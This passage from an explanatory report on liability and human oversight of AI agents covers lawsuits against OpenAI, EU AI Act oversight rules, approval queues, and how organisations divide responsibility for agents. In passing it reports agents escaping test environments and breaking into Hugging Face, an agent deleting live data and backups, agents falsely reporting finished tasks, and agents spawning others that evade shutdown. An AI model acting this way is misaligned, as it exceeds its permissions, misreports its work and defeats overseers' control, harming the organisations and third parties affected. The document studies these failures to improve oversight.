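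The test for operators is less clear, because recklessness normally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. If the agent has to be reckless, courts will again have to look for a state of mind in software. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as wanting users to be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which avoids the problem because it applies recklessness only to people. The bill is not law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

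### The suits against OpenAI

Florida, California and a nonprofit organisation are suing OpenAI. The nonprofit is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).

| Who sued | Date in 2026 | Main claim | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | 1 June | OpenAI hid the risks of ChatGPT and marketed it deceptively, including to children | Limits on how OpenAI develops and advertises its models |
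| LASST | 29 September | The agents' break-in at Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law | An order to keep the agents out of other people's systems |
| California's attorney general | 16 November | Unsafe testing and misleading promises amount to unfair competition and a public nuisance | Changes in how OpenAI works, surrender of profits, and penalties |

The Florida case began before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was originally about harm from chatbots. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office names Sam Altman personally among the defendants. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida has since asked for a temporary injunction and cited agents that escaped their test environments.

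Of the claims, LASST's is the most directly about the agents, but LASST is in the weakest position to sue. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group does not believe it was hacked itself, and relies on the state's unfair competition law for its right to sue. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educate regulators and the public. LASST's founder decided that "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not.

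California's computer crime law applies to anyone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission or causes someone else to. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but that section only removes a defence, so LASST still has to prove knowledge. OpenAI's staff knew by late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. This helps LASST's case but does not show that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

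California's case does not depend on anyone having intended the hack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. That argument suits the case because OpenAI had several warnings. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

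The penalties could be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total might be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people it found OpenAI had misled.

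A court order is likely to matter more. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them. The suit does not seek to recover Hugging Face's losses.

### Contracts that pass liability to the customer

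While legislators try to make developers liable, developers are writing contracts that shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one of the largest developers' updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

A contract term that makes the deployer solely responsible binds only the companies that agreed to it. Moffatt could claim from Air Canada regardless of what the airline had agreed with its software supplier, and a victim who never signed anything can still sue the developer for negligence. The term determines which company bears the loss once the victim has been compensated. Custers and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine failure, where the airline can claim from the aircraft manufacturer, which can claim from the engine maker. Such claims move the loss towards whoever could have prevented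 it, but a deployer that has accepted sole responsibility cannot make them.

The developer could fairly object that it cannot see how each customer uses its model. PocketOS, for example, gave its coding agent access to a token that could delete live data, and no contract should make the model developer pay for that. But the clause also seems to cover mistakes that only the developer could have prevented, such as a vulnerability to forged emails that affects every customer. If customers pay for those, the developer has less financial reason to fix them, though it would still risk losing business.

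Some bills would limit this practice. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes duties that an agent's provider would owe users and that no contract could waive, including duties to act prudently and to keep records users can review. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July. The bill seems meant more for individual users than for companies like the wholesaler.

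Other proposals would help victims sue developers directly. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

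### Which gaps remain

For Custers and colleagues, a liability gap is a mismatch between who is liable and who is morally responsible. There is none when lightning strikes someone, just as a storm leaves no responsibility gap. A drone that swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and crashes onto a person is different, because people chose to build it and fly it. Custers and colleagues distinguish four types:

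1. **Nobody is liable.** The drone did what its makers intended and its operator could not influence it, so the injured person may find nobody to claim from.
2. **The wrong party is liable.** The law or the company blames the person nearest to the system, although that person had little control.
3. **Several parties are liable and blame one another.** Each points to the others, and the victim may collect from none of them.
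4. **Several legal systems compete.** Each party relies on the one that suits it, and a developer that obeyed the law where it works may be out of reach where the harm happened.

It is now fairly rare for nobody to be liable when an organisation's AI agent causes harm. Customers and suppliers can nearly always claim from the company they dealt with. A gap remains for strangers with a purely financial loss, when everyone took reasonable care, and in criminal law, when nobody had the necessary intention.

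Placing liability on the wrong party is probably the most common of the four. Contract terms encourage it by making deployers pay for weaknesses in a model they cannot inspect. A clerk who loses her job over a 14-second check is in a similar position. The Tesla verdict shows that a court can correct this by dividing the fault, but most disputes are too small to reach a jury.

The four organisations behind the deletion at PocketOS could keep blaming one another. The car rental companies can still claim from PocketOS, which had a contract with them. But if PocketOS is too small to pay, whether they recover their loss depends on a dispute among three larger companies with which they have no contract.

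Competition between legal systems will matter more after 9 December 2026, when the EU's rules for software will be stricter than those in some countries where developers work. The EU's directive partly addresses this by making importers liable for products from outside the EU. That does not help a business that suffers a financial loss, and its contract may well require it to bring disputes to a court near the developer.

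Custers and colleagues want to replace liability gaps with overlapping liability. A law might presume that everyone involved in an AI system is liable unless they can prove that they had no duty of care. It might also recognise partial duties, such as a clerk's duty to report that an agent is misreading emails even if the clerk cannot fix it. They accept that the approach could discourage innovation, would not close every gap, and would leave courts to work out the details.

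Dividing liability in proportion to responsibility can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose the wholesaler's agent leaks a supplier's confidential prices, the supplier loses £60,000, and a court holds the vendor 50% responsible, the developer 30% and the wholesaler 20%. If the vendor is bankrupt, the supplier collects only £30,000. Under joint and several liability, which Custers and colleagues reject, the supplier could collect the full £60,000 from the wholesaler, even though the wholesaler was only 20% responsible. Somebody has to bear the risk that the vendor cannot pay, and it is hard to see why it should be the supplier, the only party with no responsibility for the leak.

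### Strict liability, insurance and the law of dogs

Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove carelessness, which helps most when the defendant holds the evidence or nobody was careless. Companies would also have less to gain from unclear arrangements, since an organisation that pays either way has no reason to avoid knowing what its agents do. However, a careful company would pay as much for a given accident as a careless one, though it should have fewer accidents. Small firms might avoid useful agents because one rare mistake could ruin them.

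The Institute for Law & AI recommends strict liability for developers and some deployers, but only for attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, because small, hostile users could never pay for such damage. That reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary office mistakes, where the deployer can usually pay. For those, strict liability makes sense for the developer when a defect affects many customers, and for the deployer when the harm comes from permissions it granted.

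Compulsory insurance would pay victims even if the company at fault is bankrupt, which is why most countries require it for cars. An insurer could also charge less to a wholesaler whose agent cannot change bank details without a person's approval, which would reward care before any accident. But agents are harder to price than cars, because motor insurers have records of millions of crashes, while agents have a short history and developers replace their models every few months. If insurers charged everyone the same price, insurance would weaken the incentive to be careful. One new version of a popular model could also cause the same mistake at thousands of companies in a single day, and losses that arrive together are much harder to insure.

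Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have turned to medieval English law on animals. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for the system | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot, whose owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered, which society mostly tolerates |
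| **High risk** | Pit bull: software that sets priorities in an emergency room, under closer regulation and with a liable owner | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents, which regulators should keep away from anything dangerous |

Weinstock suggests that agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner, permissions and abilities. This would help find someone who is in fact responsible, since a supplier that receives a strange message from an agent could at least learn who owns it. A dog tag would not have changed much in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents belonged to OpenAI throughout. Harvard Magazine offers that attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents would have been closer to pit bulls whose owner had left the gate open.

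Weinstock proposes treating agents that nobody can trace to a person as the law treats corporations, and compensating victims through an industry-funded insurance pool, a government fund, or shared liability. The funds are a sensible last resort for systems that really have no owner. Legal personhood is riskier, because a corporation partly shields its owners from liability, and a company could put its most dangerous agents into a corporation with no money. Custers and colleagues note that a European Parliament committee once suggested legal personhood for robots, but that the idea never reached the Commission's agenda.

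### What the wholesaler would have to pay

The wholesaler deals in pounds, so this example assumes English law. The supplier can claim its unpaid £48,000 under its contract with the wholesaler, because paying somebody else does not normally settle the debt.

The box maker, whom the agent paid 60 days late, has an equally clear but much smaller claim. Under the Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998, a business can normally charge interest at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. On a debt of £9,000, the eight points alone come to about £118 for 60 days, and the box maker can add a fixed £70. These sums hardly compensate a family firm that could not pay its staff, and they give the finance director little reason to change the agent's target, especially as many small suppliers would rather not demand interest from a large customer.

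If a wholesaler's AI agent entered a supplier's system with a password from an old email, the supplier would have to sue the wholesaler for negligence, and would need the wholesaler's records to prove it. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a prosecutor would have to show that a person knew the access was unauthorised. The wholesaler would probably face no criminal charge unless someone there had noticed and let the agent continue.

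The wholesaler could then try to recover its £48,000. It could sue the fraudster if he were found. Suing the clerk would be pointless, as she could not pay and had no time to check. It could also sue the developer, but it may have accepted sole responsibility in their contract. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion of liability in a company's standard terms, and a clause is unlikely to protect a developer that lied about a weakness it knew of. The developer could point out that the payments manager had read the bank's warning and still let the agent change bank details on its own, and that the agent only proposed the payment, which a clerk at the wholesaler approved.

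## Does human approval of an agent's decisions make anyone responsible for them?

The clerk who approved the £48,000 payment had the power to refuse it. Organisations often require a person's approval so that someone will be responsible for what an agent does. The wholesaler could tell the supplier or a court that a member of staff had checked the payment. But an approver who lacks the means to understand a decision does not meet the knowledge condition for blame, and one who has no practical way to refuse it does not meet the control condition. So whether the clerk's approval makes her responsible depends on how much time, information and power she had.

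### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most organisations will encounter this class through a list of uses called Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, managing workers, credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The list does not include paying suppliers, so the rules probably don't cover the wholesaler's payments agent. They would cover an agent that screened job applicants for its Dublin office. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces wording that also covers systems public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits, which would include a new Robodebt if it ran on AI.

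The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who approves its results, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable an overseer to:

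- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the regulator. They must also choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

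The word "support" could matter a lot. Suppose the wholesaler's recruitment agent proposes to reject 900 applicants, and one personnel officer has four hours to approve the rejections, or 16 seconds for each applicant. However competent she is, it would be hard to argue that her employer has given her the support she needs.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies twice missing their deadline for the technical standards.

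Legal 500 notes that the EU AI Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that buys a recruitment agent in November 2027 may therefore never have these duties towards its applicants, unless the developer significantly redesigns the product. All developers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*. Training is useful, but it does not give staff more time to review each decision.

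### Understanding and stopping an agent in time

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes overseers can understand what a system is doing as it acts and can halt or reverse its actions, and that these assumptions often fail for agents. Agents can act in large numbers and faster than people can follow, and people understand little of how agents reach their decisions. An automatic stop button works only if someone has specified in advance which events should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Some actions can't be reversed because they leave no safe earlier state to return to.

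To stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, which also removed the backups, an overseer with a stop button would have had to be watching at that moment and understand what the command would do.

The argument is weaker for payments, because a payment can wait until somebody releases it. Article 14 is also flexible, since it requires measures that suit the system's risks and autonomy. A developer could comply by making its agent hold every irreversible action for approval. That solves the problem of speed, but somebody then has to understand every action in the queue.

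Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act requires developers to specify oversight measures without requiring deployers to carry them out. This seems a little too strong. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, and Article 26 lets them organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the oversight measures, which implies that they must implement them somehow. But the article does not say how many overseers a deployer needs or how long each decision should take, and whether the queue gets any real attention depends on both.

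### Two clerks and 4,000 payments

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, model what happens when such a queue outgrows the people who check it. Their main example is software development, where agents write code, automated tests run, and a person signs off each change. They apply the model to any decision that is irreversible or where errors are costly, and they name payments as one. It uses two properties that a person may or may not have:

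- **Authority** is the formal right to make the decision take effect, whether or not the person understands it.
- **Capacity** is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong, well enough to answer for it.

A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody had both. In symbols, where D is the decision and E ranges over everyone who might have been responsible:

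Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Capacity depends on time and access as well as skill, so the model compares two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and H is the number that people can properly verify in that period. When G is no greater than H, approvers can understand what they sign. When G is far greater, they still have the authority to approve decisions but no longer have the capacity to understand them.

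Suppose each of the wholesaler's two clerks has six hours a day for approvals, after breaks and other work. A proper check means opening the invoice and the emails behind it, comparing them with the order, and ringing the supplier if anything has changed. If that takes six minutes on average, each clerk can verify 60 payments a day, so H is 120. G is 4,000, so G/H is about 33. If the clerks approve all 4,000 payments, they have an average of 10.8 seconds for each.

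The six minutes are only an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it.

| Length of a proper check | Payments two clerks can verify in a day (H) | G/H | Clerks needed to verify all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 120 | 33 | 67 |
| 2 minutes | 360 | 11 | 23 |
| 30 seconds | 1,440 | 2.8 | 6 |

The wholesaler's rules require a clerk to approve each payment, so the clerks have to spread their time evenly, and no payment gets a proper check. If they instead picked 120 payments at random and checked those properly, the forged one would have had a 3% chance of a proper check.

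After the fraud, an investigator would find that the clerk relied on the screen, which drew on the supplier's record, and that the record came from the agent, which had relied on an email. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that nobody in such a chain needs to have broken a rule. They also distinguish this from automation bias. A clerk with 10.8 seconds relies on the screen because she has no alternative, so making her aware of the bias, as Article 14 requires for high-risk systems, would not help her.

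Some of their claims are more doubtful. They argue that once G passes some multiple of H, which they call τ, checking stops working altogether instead of getting gradually worse. But a clerk with one minute can still notice an amount ten times larger than usual, even if she would miss a forged email. They also assume that G can grow without limit. That is reasonable for code, because a company can always start more agents, but the wholesaler's payments can only grow as fast as its trade.

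The most important claim is that responsibility becomes "structurally undefined". That may be true of the individual payment, but somebody also decided to give two clerks 4,000 payments a day, or allowed it to happen. That decision came up perhaps once a year, and whoever made it had time to work out how long the clerks would have for each payment. In the terms of Jiang and Naumov's work on responsibility gaps, a person who could have ensured that somebody was able to check the payments is responsible for the vacuum, even if nobody is responsible for the individual payment.

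Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. An organisation can slow its agents to a rate that people can check, and lose much of the benefit. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions or for the system, and accept that some individual decisions will be wrong. Or it can let the system decide and accept liability for the results as an organisation. They admit that the last option formalises the responsibility vacuum without filling it. It would at least be more transparent than the wholesaler's current arrangement, in which the agent effectively decides and a clerk's name appears on the record.

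### Why more automated checks can mean less review

A natural response to the fraud would be to add automated checks, but these could miss the same forgery. Suppose the payments manager adds four green ticks to the clerks' screen to show that the supplier exists, the invoice matches an order, the amount is in the normal range, and the bank account matches the supplier's record. A clerk can read all four in about three seconds. The forged payment would have passed every check because the agent had already entered the fraudster's account in the supplier's record.

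Romanchuk and Bondar argue that such checks reduce real review in two ways. When time is short, people read the tick instead of the email because it is quicker. Over time, clerks also stop opening emails and new clerks never learn to, so H falls even though the company employs as many people as before. The approval record does not show this, because it looks the same whether the clerk spent six minutes or three seconds.

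The checks can still be useful. A rule that blocked payments to any account changed in the past month would have stopped the fraud, which the clerks failed to do. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that automated tests make software more reliable, but claim only that the tests do not make the approver responsible. The checks could also increase real review by taking over part of the clerk's work. If software reliably matched invoices to orders, a clerk could spend the time she saved on the emails. That depends on whether her manager lets her keep the time or gives her more payments to approve, and Romanchuk and Bondar assume that organisations prefer speed.

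They offer a schematic case study and no measurements, and they say that the argument does not need data. That is true of the claim that 120 is less than 4,000, but how often approvers tick without reading is a question about behaviour. An organisation could investigate it by recording how long approvers take and how often they refuse. Approval rates alone are ambiguous, because a rate of 99.9% could mean that the approvers are careless or that the agent is very good. A better test would be to plant known errors in the queue and count how many the approvers catch.

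### The person who takes the blame

An organisation can still benefit from an approver who cannot really check decisions, because people will probably blame her for failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even though she had little control.

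One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve in the cooling system stuck open, and water escaped from the reactor. A control-room light showed that the system had signalled the valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed it had. Other instruments led them to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

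Many people blamed the operators, who had made the accident much worse. But they had acted on what their instruments seemed to show, while more than a hundred alarms were going off. The presidential commission that investigated also criticised their training, the plant's procedures and the design of the control room. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators. Elish argues that control had moved into the design of the system while responsibility stayed with the people in the room.

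The tick shows that a payment matches a record the agent has just altered. Like the light at Three Mile Island, it is accurate but shows something slightly different from what the operator needs to know. If the wholesaler dismissed the clerk over the £48,000, she would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, and the company could replace her without changing the queue.

Not everyone who takes the blame is a crumple zone. The driver in the Tesla case was reaching for his phone and could have watched the road. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same time and information would probably have prevented the harm. By that test the clerk is clearly a crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island are a less clear case, because they had several hours and some readings suggested that water was escaping.

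### How responsible do overseers feel?

People who oversee a system may also blame themselves more or less than they should. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with a simulated delivery drone. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274. Each participant watched ten short videos of flights that ran into a problem, such as bad weather. When each video stopped, the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

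A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or only one action. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

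People with one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. In the first nine flights, people with one action chose correctly more often, and faster, while having two or four actions instead of six made no significant difference to accuracy.

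Restricting the overseer therefore made the drone safer only when it left her a single option, and that was also when she stopped feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such a case, since the human seems to add little. Participants with one option were accurate because the AI was, and the researchers had made it perfect for nine flights. These participants could change the outcome only by refusing, which they did 22 times in about 700 decisions.

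The wholesaler's clerk is closest to this group, because the agent proposes one payment and she can approve or reject it. But her agent makes mistakes, so if she approved whatever it proposed, her error rate would be the same as the agent's. She would feel less responsible without the gain in accuracy.

The result for people with more options may be more troubling. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the last flight, but those with several buttons still felt more responsible for it than those with one. Feeling responsible is therefore poor evidence of control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", options that make no difference to the outcome. A company could let its clerks choose between "approve", "approve with note" and "approve and flag", and they might feel more accountable for payments without being any more able to stop them.

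The study is limited because participants were not experts in overseeing such systems and probably had little experience with drones, the simulated crash hurt nobody, and the researchers did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone. The abstract also reports that judgments of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, while the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The main finding does not depend on this result, and it fits the research on teams in which people feel quite responsible despite having an AI teammate, since those people were also imagining a role in which they made real decisions.

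### Setting limits before the agent acts

If nobody can properly check 4,000 payments, a person could instead decide beforehand what the agent may do. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call approving or interrupting an agent's actions reactive oversight. They argue that agents also need anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the conditions under which the agent acts, inspects what it did, and revises the conditions. The written conditions form a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content.

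| Part of the agenda | What it settles | How it might look at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Pay correct invoices by their due date, even if that leaves less cash at the end of the quarter |
| Boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | It may propose payments but may not change bank details |
| Considerations | What to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | A small supplier may be unable to pay its staff if its money is late |
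| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand over to a person | It has found two invoices for the same order |

One advantage of an agenda is that it can deal with patterns. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a professor's diary. Each refusal seems reasonable, but the agent disproportionately declines requests from students, and the professor would be dismayed to learn it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar problem in a real experiment, in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine and lost money over a month, partly by giving discounts to employees who asked for them. Someone approving the discounts one at a time might have allowed them all.

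A related weakness of approval queues is that they contain only what the agent proposes. When the wholesaler's agent held back the box maker's money, no payment appeared on a clerk's screen, so the clerk had nothing to refuse. A rule about due dates and a monthly list of late payments would cover that case.

Setting limits also moves the decision to a point where someone can have both the authority and the capacity to make it. The payments manager might spend a day each month revising the agenda. G is then one decision a month, which one person can easily think through.

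Baum and colleagues argue that this arrangement settles who must answer for harm. Kiener is one of the paper's co-authors, and it builds on his view that people can be answerable without fault. Someone who sets an agent's limits has a chance to take precautions before it acts, so she owes an explanation if it causes a harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she could not have foreseen the particular event. Whether she is also to blame depends on what went wrong:

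- **The limits were reasonable and harm happened anyway.** The manager must explain but is not to blame.
- **The limits were inadequate.** The manager let the agent change bank details after the bank's warning, and is to blame unless there is a good excuse.
- **Nobody read the results.** The manager never opened the list of late payments, and the same applies.
- **The agent did not keep to the limits.** The manager had forbidden changes to bank details, and the agent made one. The developer must answer for this.

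As in Kiener's earlier work, both parties can be fully answerable for the same harm. The account neither closes nor is meant to close the narrow gap in blame that remains when everyone was careful.

The responsibilities of manager and developer can overlap, although the list separates them. A manager can write a limit into the agent's instructions or remove its permission to edit supplier records. The agent may misread or ignore an instruction, but it cannot use a permission it doesn't have. General reminders about honesty often did not prevent dishonesty in the language models that Köbis and colleagues tested. Developers have since replaced those models, but this difference between instructions and permissions applies to any model. If the manager relied on an instruction when she could easily have removed the permission, she shares the fault with the developer.

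Limits can only cover dangers somebody has thought of. The manager knew about forged bank details because the bank had sent a warning, but nobody at the wholesaler had imagined that the agent would use a password from an old email to log in to a supplier's system. A list of permitted actions protects against surprises better than a list of forbidden ones, since an agent that can only read invoices, read orders and propose payments cannot log in anywhere. But such an agent is less useful, and a company that wants it to solve unexpected problems will be tempted to allow more.

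Inspection is the weakest point, because it brings back the problem of capacity. The agent prepares about 80,000 payments in a month of 20 working days, and the manager cannot read all their records. Baum and colleagues say that a system fails their standard if no human can realistically read its records. The manager will therefore need summaries, which are also quick signals used in place of the evidence. A table of average payment times by size of supplier would reveal what was happening to the box maker, but not a single forged email. Baum and colleagues also cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so summaries that the agent writes itself are even less trustworthy.

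The safeguard can also become a formality. A company could write an impressive agenda, schedule quarterly reviews and change nothing, much as it can collect a clerk's approvals for show. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework only makes this easier to notice. They also accept the demanding consequence that an organisation should not yet deploy a high-risk agent it cannot properly oversee in this way.

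Their claim that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 seems right if it adds to reactive oversight rather than replacing it. The article requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use and can interrupt it. On their reading, setting limits counts as part of use because each run of an agent begins with someone's instructions. But setting limits in advance does not provide a stop button, so the deployer still needs a person who can halt the agent and knows when to do it.

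The paper assumes that one person delegates to the agent, sets its agenda and inspects the results, as the professor does with her diary. It does not extend its account of responsibility to several people who share the job, or to an institution that delegates, which are the cases that matter most to organisations. At the wholesaler, the finance director sets the cash target, IT grants the permissions and the payments manager writes the instructions. A supplier might reasonably ask any of them why the agent was able to change the supplier's bank details.

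## Who inside an organisation should answer for an agent?

Naming one person to answer for the agent isn't enough, although it would be the wholesaler's simplest response, because few employees have all the powers needed to control an agent. The finance director can pay for a third clerk but has never seen the agent's settings. IT can remove a permission in a minute but doesn't know which suppliers would go bankrupt if they weren't paid.

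Four frameworks suggest how to divide the work:

- NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is a voluntary guide to the risks of every kind of AI, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST is revising it.
- IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and deals only with agents. It is also voluntary, but the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.
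- The Berkeley profile, from a research centre at the University of California, extends NIST's framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises it.
- Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, wrote for the Australian government about agents that deal with one another, including agents that belong to different organisations.

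Each of the five roles below appears in at least one framework, but no framework lists exactly these five. The four gaps come from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. The frameworks don't use their terms, so matching the roles to the gaps is an interpretation.

| Role | Duties | Powers it needs | Gap it is mainly meant to close | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving executive | Decide what the agent is for, how much risk is acceptable and how many people will watch it | Refuse or end the use, and pay for staff | Active responsibility | Finance director |
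| Named owner | Know what the agent does, act on warnings and answer complaints | Change its limits, suspend it and question everyone else involved | Moral accountability | Payments manager |
| Configuring team | Build, test and update the agent, and record its settings | Refuse a permission or an update that looks unsafe | Active responsibility | IT department |
| Overseer | Judge the cases that need a person | Time, evidence, and the right to reject a case or pause the agent | Culpability | The two clerks |
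| Independent reviewer | Check whether the other four do their jobs | See every log and report to the board | Public accountability | An auditor from outside the finance department |

### The executive and the owner

NIST wants an organisation's executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of its AI systems. IMDA more specifically suggests that board members, executives or department heads set the goals for agents, decide which uses are acceptable and what data the agents may access, and choose the overall approach to risk.

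At the wholesaler, the finance director would have to approve the agent's purpose in writing, including whether it may pay anyone late. Until now she could request more cash at the end of the quarter without asking where it came from. She would also have to decide how many clerks the agent needs, which nobody did when the workload grew until clerks had 14 seconds for each payment.

NIST's term "executive leadership" refers to a group. Five managers who each approved one budget cut could all belong to it, and the problem of many hands would remain. The wholesaler should therefore name the finance director herself.

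Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent to a "named, operationally accountable owner" who oversees its configuration and behaviour. They compare this person to a manager, who answers for what human staff do. The owner's job is harder than a manager's in one respect, because an agent is less likely than a clerk to question a strange request.

IMDA describes how the accounting firm PwC has divided these jobs in Singapore, where three agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use and proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the system and manages updates, and subject specialists review every draft.

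PwC's owner answers for whether the agents have good oversight, not for each sentence they write. This is a sensible model for the payments manager, who cannot read 80,000 payments a month but can easily work out that two clerks are too few to do it. But PwC's case is easier than the wholesaler's, because a specialist can correct a bad draft before anyone relies on it, whereas a payment to a fraudster may be gone within minutes.

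In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make says an agent needs a named owner: "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend the agent's work.

Suspending an agent may not be enough, because it may already have passed work to other agents or shared its access keys with them, and those agents will carry on. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the Berkeley profile for treating shutdown as though there were only one agent to stop. The payments manager should therefore have the power to stop both the agent and any others it has started, and to revoke any credentials it has used.

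### The people who build, watch and check

IMDA makes product teams responsible for testing an agent before release and monitoring it afterwards. At PwC, the technical team also handles changes to the underlying model, so that users don't have to. Under an arrangement like this, one team would have been responsible for testing the payments manager's old instructions with the new model, and it might have caught the loophole that the overnight update left in them.

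The configuring team can also act as a check on the owner. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations have long separated duties so that nobody can both start and approve an important action. If the payments manager had needed to ask IT and give a reason before letting the agent change bank details, a second person could have objected.

IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Elsayed and Jones (2026) heard about a related problem in interviews for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. Agents often run with their creator's access, so if a hospital employee who can see patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague, the colleague can see those records too. IMDA's rule does not prevent this, because the agent has no more access than its creator.

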